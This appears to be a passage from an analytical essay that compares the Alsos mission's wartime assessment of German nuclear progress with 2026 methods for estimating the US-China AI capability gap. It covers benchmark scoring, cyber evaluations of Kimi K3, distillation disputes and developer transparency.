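By the fall of 1943, Groves and his security chief, John Lansdale, had decided that they would get reliable information only by going to the German laboratories. Lansdale wanted to arrive before retreating Germans destroyed the records or Allied soldiers looted them. Boris Pash, a soldier, commanded the resulting Alsos mission. Its official task was to study enemy military science in general, which hid its interest in the bomb. Somebody in Army intelligence chose the name, Greek for "grove". Groves was horrified but kept it because changing it would have attracted attention.

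The Alsos mission learned little about the bomb in Italy in the winter of 1943–44. In Paris in August 1944, Joliot-Curie told Pash's team that the Germans had made little progress. Goudsmit, who had joined as chief scientist that spring, thought Joliot-Curie knew nothing about what was going on inside Germany. Goudsmit was a good choice because he knew many German physicists personally and knew nothing about the Manhattan Project that he could reveal if captured.

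In November 1944 the mission entered Strasbourg, where several German nuclear physicists had been working, and Goudsmit and a colleague read the captured files. These were mostly ordinary correspondence, but they included gossip and small indiscretions that only a physicist would understand. According to HistoryNet, the two men concluded that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235, and had started on a reactor but never achieved a chain reaction. The Germans had in fact tried separation in small centrifuge experiments, but they had not begun production. Goudsmit judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

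These letters were the best evidence the Allies obtained during the war, because people inside the program wrote them without expecting the Allies to read them. Goudsmit still was not sure of his conclusion until Alsos had confirmed it with further investigations, because one university's files could not rule out a separate project elsewhere in Germany.

### How much a failed search proves

Suppose that an intelligence officer at the end of 1943 thinks it equally likely that Germany has a serious bomb program and that it doesn't. The officer also thinks that Allied intelligence would have a 20 percent chance of missing a real program. The search finds nothing. (These numbers are only illustrative; nobody at the time wrote them down.) In 100 such situations there would be 50 real programs, of which the search would miss 10. In the other 50 there would be nothing to find. A search that comes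 up empty therefore leaves 60 situations, and in 10 of them the program is real:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 percent

The failed search has cut the probability from one-half to about one-sixth. How far it falls depends on how good the search is:

| Chance of missing a real program | Chance that one exists, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |

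American intelligence often reasoned as if a real German nuclear program would look exactly like no program. On that assumption, a lack of evidence could not show whether a program existed. The Allies learned a good deal about German rockets, which had to be flown in tests that people could see, and almost nothing about uranium. Houghton recounts that the Americans took this as a sign that the Germans guarded the uranium work especially closely. German journals were also printing work on atomic physics that American censorship would have stopped, and the Americans decided that the Nazis were trying to fool them. In March 1944 Oppenheimer considered one such article, on the half-life of uranium-238. It suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

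A better reason for doubting the search was that the Allies looked mostly for huge plants, because the Americans had found that they needed them. Oppenheimer told Furman that the Germans might have discovered a way for someone to separate isotopes "in his kitchen sink". If such a shortcut existed, aerial photographs and the lack of an industrial effort would be weak evidence about German progress.

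Groves would not have stopped the American project while the chance of a German program was still 17 percent. The odds against a German program were then about five to one, so stopping would have made sense only if the harm from facing a German bomb without an American one was less than about five times the cost of continuing unnecessarily. Groves would have put the harm far higher. A second search, equally good and independent, would have lowered the chance to about 4 percent and raised the break-even ratio to 25, and he would still have continued. The searches were not independent, however, because a well-hidden underground plant could have escaped several of them for the same reason.

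But Groves's caution was also convenient for him, because, as Wellerstein argues, a German bomb was so unacceptable a prospect that he could use the uncertainty to justify nearly anything. By 1944 the Americans also knew how large and conspicuous their own effort had become, and Wellerstein thinks that believing the Germans could finish in time would have meant imagining them performing miracles. This is a good objection to how Groves handled the evidence. He asked for every doubt to be removed, which no search from outside could have done, and gave little weight to how unlikely the remaining possibilities had become.

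### What Germany knew about the Manhattan Project

Germany's intelligence on the Allies was far worse, even though the Allies had a large program to find. About 485,000 people, roughly one American in 250, worked on the Manhattan Project at some point. The contractor for one Oak Ridge plant interviewed some 400,000 applicants. German intelligence seems to have missed all of it, although Soviet spies got in. Even a program this large can escape a rival whose spies are poor enough.

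A little information about the American program reached the German physicists. A contact sent Heisenberg news from the Zurich institute of Scherrer, who was also helping the OSS. The contact once reported that the Americans had built a heavy-water plant. This was true, but the Americans relied on graphite and built such plants as a backup, so the report would only have confirmed the Germans in their own approach. Heisenberg also recalled an official asking him in 1944 about a rumor that the Americans would drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In one account he answered "No", and in another he said it was "absolutely possible".

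In February 1945, Germany asked the FBI's double agent about protection from neutrons and the coating of uranium rods as well as heavy water, but not about enrichment. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from someone trying to build a reactor, not from someone investigating a foreign bomb. That month, by Goudsmit's account, Rosbaud asked Walther Gerlach, who by then oversaw the German program, whether Allied scientists might know as much as he did or more. Gerlach still believed the Allies would want to learn from the German research.

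When the news of Hiroshima came, the British were recording ten German scientists, including Gerlach, Heisenberg and Hahn, at Farm Hall, an English country house. Hahn told the others that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, "then you're all second raters". Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When told it hadn't, he said that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. The transcripts are imperfect evidence, since only an English translation survives and the men may have suspected that someone was listening. Diebner, who ran the rival reactor group and might have heard more, said almost nothing. But the surprise of those who did talk seems real, and after the full BBC report they accepted the news and began to work out how the bomb had been made.

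## Tests of released AI models

American officials can judge a new Chinese AI model within days by giving it the same tasks as an American one, whereas Samuel Goudsmit had to wait for an army to take Strasbourg before he could judge German nuclear physics from the inside. Analysts usually express the result as a capability gap, the number of months by which one country's best known model trails the other's. In 2026, published estimates of the gap between the United States and China ranged from a couple of weeks to a year, and people looking at the same model disagreed by months. Much of the disagreement came from which tests analysts chose and how they converted scores into time.

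### How analysts turn scores into months

No single benchmark can track the gap for long, because models soon solve nearly all of an easy one and nearly all models fail a hard one at first. Testers also rarely run every model on every benchmark. To compare models, analysts treat them like students taking an exam and apply item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers developed to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

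The American testing center CAISI (2026) applied the simplest version when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

A model whose ability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ solves it half the time. In general, its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When one model's odds are divided by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability and is the same for any task. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten.

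Epoch AI, an American research group, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index in a similar way, but from overall benchmark scores instead of results on single tasks. For each benchmark, it estimates the ability a model needs to score 50 percent and how steeply scores rise with ability, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

Epoch measured the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and finding when the leading American model was last at that level. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145. None had passed OpenAI's o3, which scored 147 and had come out that April, so the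 gap was about eight months.

The measured lag depends a good deal on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI later compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This was nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with closed ones, because almost all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. Epoch found an average lag of four months when it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test data. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

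Index points give a third estimate. The open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 8 points in about seven months. The same tests can therefore support a gap of four, six or seven months without a mistake in any of these figures.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The company's own results put it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields and put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores, next to those of GPT-5.5, the best American model it tested:

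| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |

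On CAISI's ability scale GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are better by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek V4 solves it half the time, and about 60 percent of the time if DeepSeek V4 solves it 10 percent of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the ratings is between about 420 and 500 points, which means GPT-5.5's odds of success are between 11 and 18 times DeepSeek V4's.

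This factor applies to a single task, not to a benchmark total. On the hacking test, the odds implied by the two models' totals differ by a factor of only about five, because the totals include tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail. On bug fixing the factor is 1.5, which is low enough to suggest that DeepSeek V4 is closer to the frontier in some fields than in others. A single ability score cannot express that difference. In April, before CAISI published, Lambert (2026) had already complained in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that people who treat the gap as one distance lose sight of which capabilities it covers.

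*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of CAISI's evaluation. It traces the large difference in points to three of the nine tests: the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on DeepSeek V4 and estimated the rest statistically. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. These three tests carried about half the total weight because CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and hacking and abstract puzzles had only one test each. Brand and Lambert also note that on Epoch's index, the gap between open and closed models has stayed between roughly three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

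CAISI's best defense is that it committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its own report. This rules out picking tests after the fact, though a list can still lean toward fields in which American models are strong. CAISI had also found a similar pattern in November 2025 with a different set of hacking challenges, so the weakness in hacking does not depend on one unusual benchmark. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent on those challenges, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5. The two models were half a point apart on a broad test of knowledge, and Kimi was slightly ahead on one mathematics competition.

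Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch both test models in simple setups. For coding tasks, the model gets a command line and a fixed budget of text, without the software that developers train their models to use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. This probably makes all the models look worse than they are. Its effect on the gap is less clear, and Brand thinks the open models are closer in practice than Lambert does.

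Because DeepSeek had published the weights, CAISI could run the model on rented chips with the company's recommended settings. It then checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Allied scientists in 1941 could not have repeated Bothe's graphite measurement on the material he used.

The trend was also disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding steady. Part of the difference may come from measuring the gap in points instead of months. If both countries speed up and China stays eight months behind, the gap in points grows.

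### What a lead of 2.7 percent means

In March, a month before CAISI's tests, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The figure is from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as reported in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, about 39 points more than ByteDance's closed model Dola-Seed-2.0.

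Arena's ratings work like those of chess players, and 400 points again correspond to odds of ten to one. A lead of 39 points gives an expected share of wins of

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 percent

The 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside, which is a small but real lead. The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by the lower rating, and it has no meaning of its own because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the models would win as often as before, but the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent.

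The 39 points on Arena and the 460 on CAISI's scale don't contradict each other, even setting aside the difference in models, because the scales measure different things. CAISI's points reflect the odds of solving a task that has a right answer, while Arena's reflect the odds that someone will prefer one answer to another. Most everyday questions are easy enough for either model, so the vote depends on style and taste. Arena is therefore a good guide to how pleasant a Chinese chatbot is to use, but a poor guide to what a Chinese model could do in a laboratory or a cyberattack.

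### Kimi K3 and the lost lead

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). In Arena's general text ranking, K3 tied with Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8, which was recently Anthropic's best released model.

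Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further, opening with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that the gap was six to eight months. That article's headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* made a stronger claim still, but the article was about open-weight models, where China was indeed ahead.

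Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, after Fable 5 and Sol. Sol had been released seven days before K3 and Fable 5 thirty-seven days before, so matching K3 with the nearest American model would give a gap of weeks.

But 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, meaning that the model carries out tasks with software tools. None tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics. When Epoch ran its own hard mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. From the early results scaling01 calculated a score of about 155.5 on Epoch's index, which put K3 between two OpenAI models from February and March. The estimated lag depends heavily on the method:

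| Method | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch's index, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, trend lines | 6.1 |

scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand and gives 58 percent of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems. That seems right for a question about general ability, though the K3 score rested on only a handful of benchmarks, some of them run by Moonshot itself. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, came to a similar view by judgment: at least four months behind, and most likely about six.

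All the figures in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as K3 is now. A government worried about the future would rather know how long China will need to match today's best American model. scaling01 tried to estimate this for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of users on April 7. The trend for Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, eleven months after that release. The steeper trend for Moonshot's models alone reaches it in late December 2026, after about eight and a half months. Both dates are extrapolations from a few models, and one unusually good release could change them.

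The same gap in months can also mean more or less than it used to. thezvi writes that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now" because so much happens in each. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a model six months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long.

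### The cyber tests

On July 23, a week after the announcement, the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested whether K3 could turn software flaws into working attacks and whether it could break into a network.

For the first of these they used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is built around a recent flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack it reaches, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which until then had been the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached the final stage, which the most capable models reached on an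 average of 20 tasks.

That difference is too large to be due to chance. If K3 could run its own code in more than about 7 percent of such cases, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of failing all 41 times. But the tasks all come from one piece of software, so K3 might do better or worse on other software.

In the network test, The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. K3 was therefore further behind than "17 out of 32" suggests.

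K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best American models. Ten attempts are so few that a model with a 30 percent success rate would still have about a 15 percent chance of completing the attack at most once. Even one success matters to a defender, because it means that a model anyone would soon be able to download could sometimes take over a small, poorly protected network by itself, once someone had given it a way in.

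The tests refuted the claim that China had caught up across the board, because K3 was clearly behind in cyber, a field that governments care about a great deal. They did not cover ordinary coding or office work, so they left open the claim that K3 was close to the frontier there. The two bodies also called their assessment preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, while other models had taken more tests. The simulated company had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get them to do.

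UK AISI had meanwhile published a broader study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which did not yet include K3. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow tests GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On The Last Ones, where a model has to combine many skills over a long attack, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Short tests can therefore make a model seem closer to the frontier than it would be on a long task.

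Correcting the K3 headlines took a week, whereas American officials took about two years to move from Compton's alarm to Bush's cautious confidence.

### Hidden questions and practiced answers

A public benchmark becomes less reliable over time. Its questions circulate online and end up in training data, and developers can practice on similar tasks until the score rises. Models do get better at those tasks, but the score then overstates their ability at everything else. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks the likely reason is that open-weight developers work harder on the public ones. It concludes that its own index may understate the gap between open and closed models.

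K3 raised the same suspicion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, thought K3 showed a brittleness typical of models tuned to benchmarks. thezvi expected it to do worse in practice than on tests. thezvi also noted that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, so K3 typically wrote far more text per task than Fable 5 or Sol do in similar tests.

Private tests are the obvious remedy, and they work better with open-weight models, which a tester can run on its own machines without the developer seeing the questions. Testing a closed model ordinarily means sending the questions to the developer's servers. ARC-AGI-2's test set is officially "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen it. If questions did leak this way, the advantage would go to American developers, and the measured gap would be too large.

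Readers have to take results from secret benchmarks on trust. CAISI published a one-sentence description of PortBench in May and promised a fuller one later, so nobody outside could check whether its tasks were fair or its scoring was sound. Outsiders can't check Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark either, though CAISI, unlike Moonshot, does not sell any of the models it tests.

### Training on a rival's answers

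Chinese models may also score higher because of distillation from American ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The technique is normal, and DeepSeek used the outputs of its own R1 to improve a smaller model from Alibaba and published the result. But Anthropic says that Chinese developers have distilled its models without permission. In a 2026 report, listed in Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and counted more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 fake accounts. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

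It is unknown how much distillation has helped. The number of conversations shows the scale of the effort but is weak evidence of its effect. scaling01 observes that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the fall of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but followers also have an easier task because the leaders have already shown what works. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the kinds of task that the index tests.

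If a test shows that K3 can complete a network attack, that result is valid even if K3 learned the skill through distillation. But a distilled model might have gaps that common benchmarks miss. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at hacking. Distillation could have this effect because American companies block most requests for working attacks, which would leave few such answers to copy. This explanation is plausible, but the testers did not investigate it.

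Distillation matters more for predicting the gap. A developer that depends on copying can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, and it will slow down if its rivals cut off access. If Chinese developers could have made most of their progress alone, the recent trend is a better guide to the next year.

### Who publishes the numbers

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which maintains that the United States still leads. The Decoder remarks that the center likely has its own political agenda. That is a fair reason to examine its choices closely, above all the private test and the weights. But CAISI also published findings that were unwelcome to American companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American model in price and ability. According to the joint report on K3, the model could attack weak networks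 and beat every earlier open-weight model. UK AISI, part of an allied government, also reported a narrowing gap that summer.

Others who publish estimates have interests too. Moonshot has a model to sell. American companies can cite a small gap to argue for lighter regulation or for federal restrictions on Chinese models. Raffi Krikorian, the technology chief of Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, told Axios that American AI companies were "clearly worried" about open-weight models.

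Groves could keep up his doubts for years, but claims about a released AI model are much easier to check in 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek V4 and repeat the public tests. An interested party can still shift the estimate by some months by choosing benchmarks that suit it, but nobody could claim for long that a released Chinese model was three years behind or a year ahead.

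### Estimates from the fall of 2026

Moonshot and DeepSeek released new models in the fall, and most commentators thought the gap was shrinking. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) said in its September headline that China was closing it. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were about 3 percent behind, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7 percent, so Stanford and Bloomberg evidently used different scales. Such percentages can't be converted into months without knowing the scale.

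The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says the gap is two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The recent figure is close to Raschka's estimate of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The older one looks much too high, since the largest gap Epoch found at any time since 2023 was 14 months. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a larger past gap makes the progress since then look more impressive.

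The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a less flattering estimate, putting China 3 to 12 months behind. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese version of the report, appeared in September. But its coding comparison covers Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, all released by February, so it is better evidence about the beginning of the year than about the fall.

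The three-month estimate for K3.1 Pro is probably low. For K3, the trend on Epoch's broader index gave about twice the lag that the Artificial Analysis trend did, and the hacking tests showed weaknesses that neither index had made obvious. If K3.1 Pro has a similar profile, a broad set of tests with hidden questions would put it closer to six months behind. Its profile may differ, though, because Moonshot used far more compute in the later stages of its training. Scores from July and the fall also may not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its index by late October, when Interconnects reviewed K3.1 Pro.

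At the end of November the forecasts reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls, still-maturing Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The prediction concerns models that do not exist yet. It depends on how many chips Chinese developers can get, which nobody can find out by testing a model, but tests of the next Chinese releases will show whether it was right.

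## Papers, open weights and researchers: what is disclosed and what is being withdrawn

Tests measure what a rival's model can do, while papers and weights can also reveal how its developer built it, and so what they might build next. Fermi kept a single number about carbon secret in 1940, whereas DeepSeek published dozens of such numbers about its V4 models in 2026. Moonshot gave away its best model and some of the software used to train it. But companies in both countries have begun to withhold some information, and in October the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI technology.

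### What DeepSeek published about V4

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail for a competent rival to copy the design. A language model is a stack of layers that process text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. V4 Pro has 61 layers, each with 384 blocks of parameters called experts. A routing component picks six of them for each token, and one additional expert handles every token, so the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token.

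DeepSeek also explained how it reduced the computation and memory needed to process long texts. In the part of a model called attention, each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more computation and memory as the text grows. V4 Pro's layers mostly alternate between two shortcuts. One compresses every four tokens into a single entry and uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the stored data that its predecessor V3.2 needed for a text of a million tokens.

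The engineers even described some of what went wrong. The model's error repeatedly jumped during training, and going back to an earlier saved version did not prevent more jumps. They traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers and fixed it by using slightly out-of-date parameters to choose experts and by capping the extreme values. They admitted that they did not fully understand why these remedies worked, but a rival with the same problem could try both.

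A reader can also estimate how much computation the main training run took. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

This leaves out the later stages of training, the smaller experiments and any large run that DeepSeek abandoned, so the company must have used more.

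DeepSeek was much vaguer about its data. It listed "mathematical contents, codes, web pages, long documents, and other high-quality categories", without giving their sources or proportions. A rival could rebuild the model's structure from the report but would have to assemble its own training text, and much of a model's quality comes from that text.

In the report, DeepSeek also estimated that V4 Pro was about three to six months behind the best models on reasoning tasks. That is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than the gap suggested by the company's benchmark table.

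Developers learn from each other's papers. DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with Muon, a method that Moonshot's researchers had shown to work on large models. It also credits OpenAI for the technique of capping extreme values. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a version of an attention method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

### What the weights of Kimi K3 add

In late July 2026 Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A model's weights come with a configuration file that specifies how software should assemble them. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses this file to show that K3 has 93 layers. Of these, 69 use a form of attention that needs less compute because it keeps a summary of fixed size, however long the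 text is. The other 24 can draw on all the preceding text. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Readers don't have to trust Moonshot about these details, because the model would not run properly if the file were wrong.

Weights therefore give a rival firmer evidence than a paper does, along with a working model to test and retrain. But they don't record how many tokens the developer used in training, so nobody can calculate K3's training computation from the weights alone. A rival also can't use them to confirm Moonshot's statement that it raised computing efficiency by 250 percent, which depends on what the company compared K3 with.

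Anyone can inspect K3's weights, but this has not settled the most heated dispute about the model, which concerns its training data. American critics accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from leading American models. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

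### The surprise over DeepSeek R1

People can also overlook what a rival publishes. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, on January 20, 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, because investors doubted that AI would need so many chips.

Most of the grounds for that reaction had been public for weeks. In 2024 DeepSeek had published papers on its use of experts and on its memory-saving attention. It put a preview of its reasoning model online in November, and in late December it released V3, the model from which it made R1, with a report that gave the cost of the final training run as $5.6 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued at the end of January that V3 was about what one should have expected given the steady fall in training costs. As a competitor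 and a supporter of American chip controls, Amodei had reasons to play the model down, but the sequence of releases supports his argument. Someone who had followed them could have expected a cheap and fairly good reasoning model from DeepSeek in early 2025, though perhaps not in January. Soviet physicists had similarly overlooked the American paper on neptunium.

People still argue about what R1 cost, partly because they compare figures for different things:

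| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | The extra training that turned V3 into R1, according to DeepSeek |
| $5.6 million | V3's final training run, according to DeepSeek, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour |
| About $1.6 billion | DeepSeek's servers, as estimated by the research firm SemiAnalysis |

An outsider can check whether the second figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported roughly 2.7 million chip-hours for this stage. Each chip would then have averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of its maximum at the usual 16-bit precision. That is an ordinary rate for a well-run cluster, so the figure is believable. But DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which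 a government would need to know about to judge how much money and hardware it takes to produce such a model. SemiAnalysis tries to fill this gap, but its estimate depends on a count of chips that DeepSeek has not published.

K3 surprised people in much the same way eighteen months later. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* points out that K3's layers follow the same pattern as those of Kimi-Linear-48B, an earlier Moonshot model with one fifty-eighth as many parameters. A careful reader could have seen from the smaller model which design Moonshot was trying out, but not whether it would work at full size or when Moonshot would have enough chips to find out.

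### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of how much AI developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators, with a point for each item the company discloses adequately. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into building a model, including twelve on how the company acquired its data and nine on compute. The rest cover the model itself and what happens once people use it. The researchers ask companies to report on their practices. If a company doesn't, they collect what they can find in public.

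The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how their models are used and with what effects. According to Stanford CRFM's results summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025, and the number of reports fell from fourteen to seven.

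This fall of 18 points overstates the change. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image company Midjourney for the first time, and all four did badly. Without these four companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The drop in reports probably lowered scores too. In 2024, companies used their reports to reveal new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so a company that stopped writing a report would tend to lose points even if it told the public as much as before.

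The leading American developers' scores fell by less than the average. Under stricter criteria, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Much of these companies' secrecy predates the index. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Google earned no points for basic model information, which includes size and architecture. One chapter of DeepSeek's report discloses more about the structure of V4 Pro than official documents disclose about that of an American frontier model.

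That difference hardly shows in the scores, because the index measures openness to the public, not usefulness to a rival. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both had published weights. American companies did better on average mainly because they disclosed more about how they monitor the use of their models and whom they hold accountable. Such disclosures are good, but they would not help anyone build a competing model.

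The index also provides little evidence that companies go quiet when they make a breakthrough. Meta lost 29 points, more than any other American company. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, a model that many developers found disappointing. Google was late with the report for Gemini 2.5, which was among the best models of its time. A reader could not have told from the missing reports alone which company was ahead.

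### Chinese models, opened and closed

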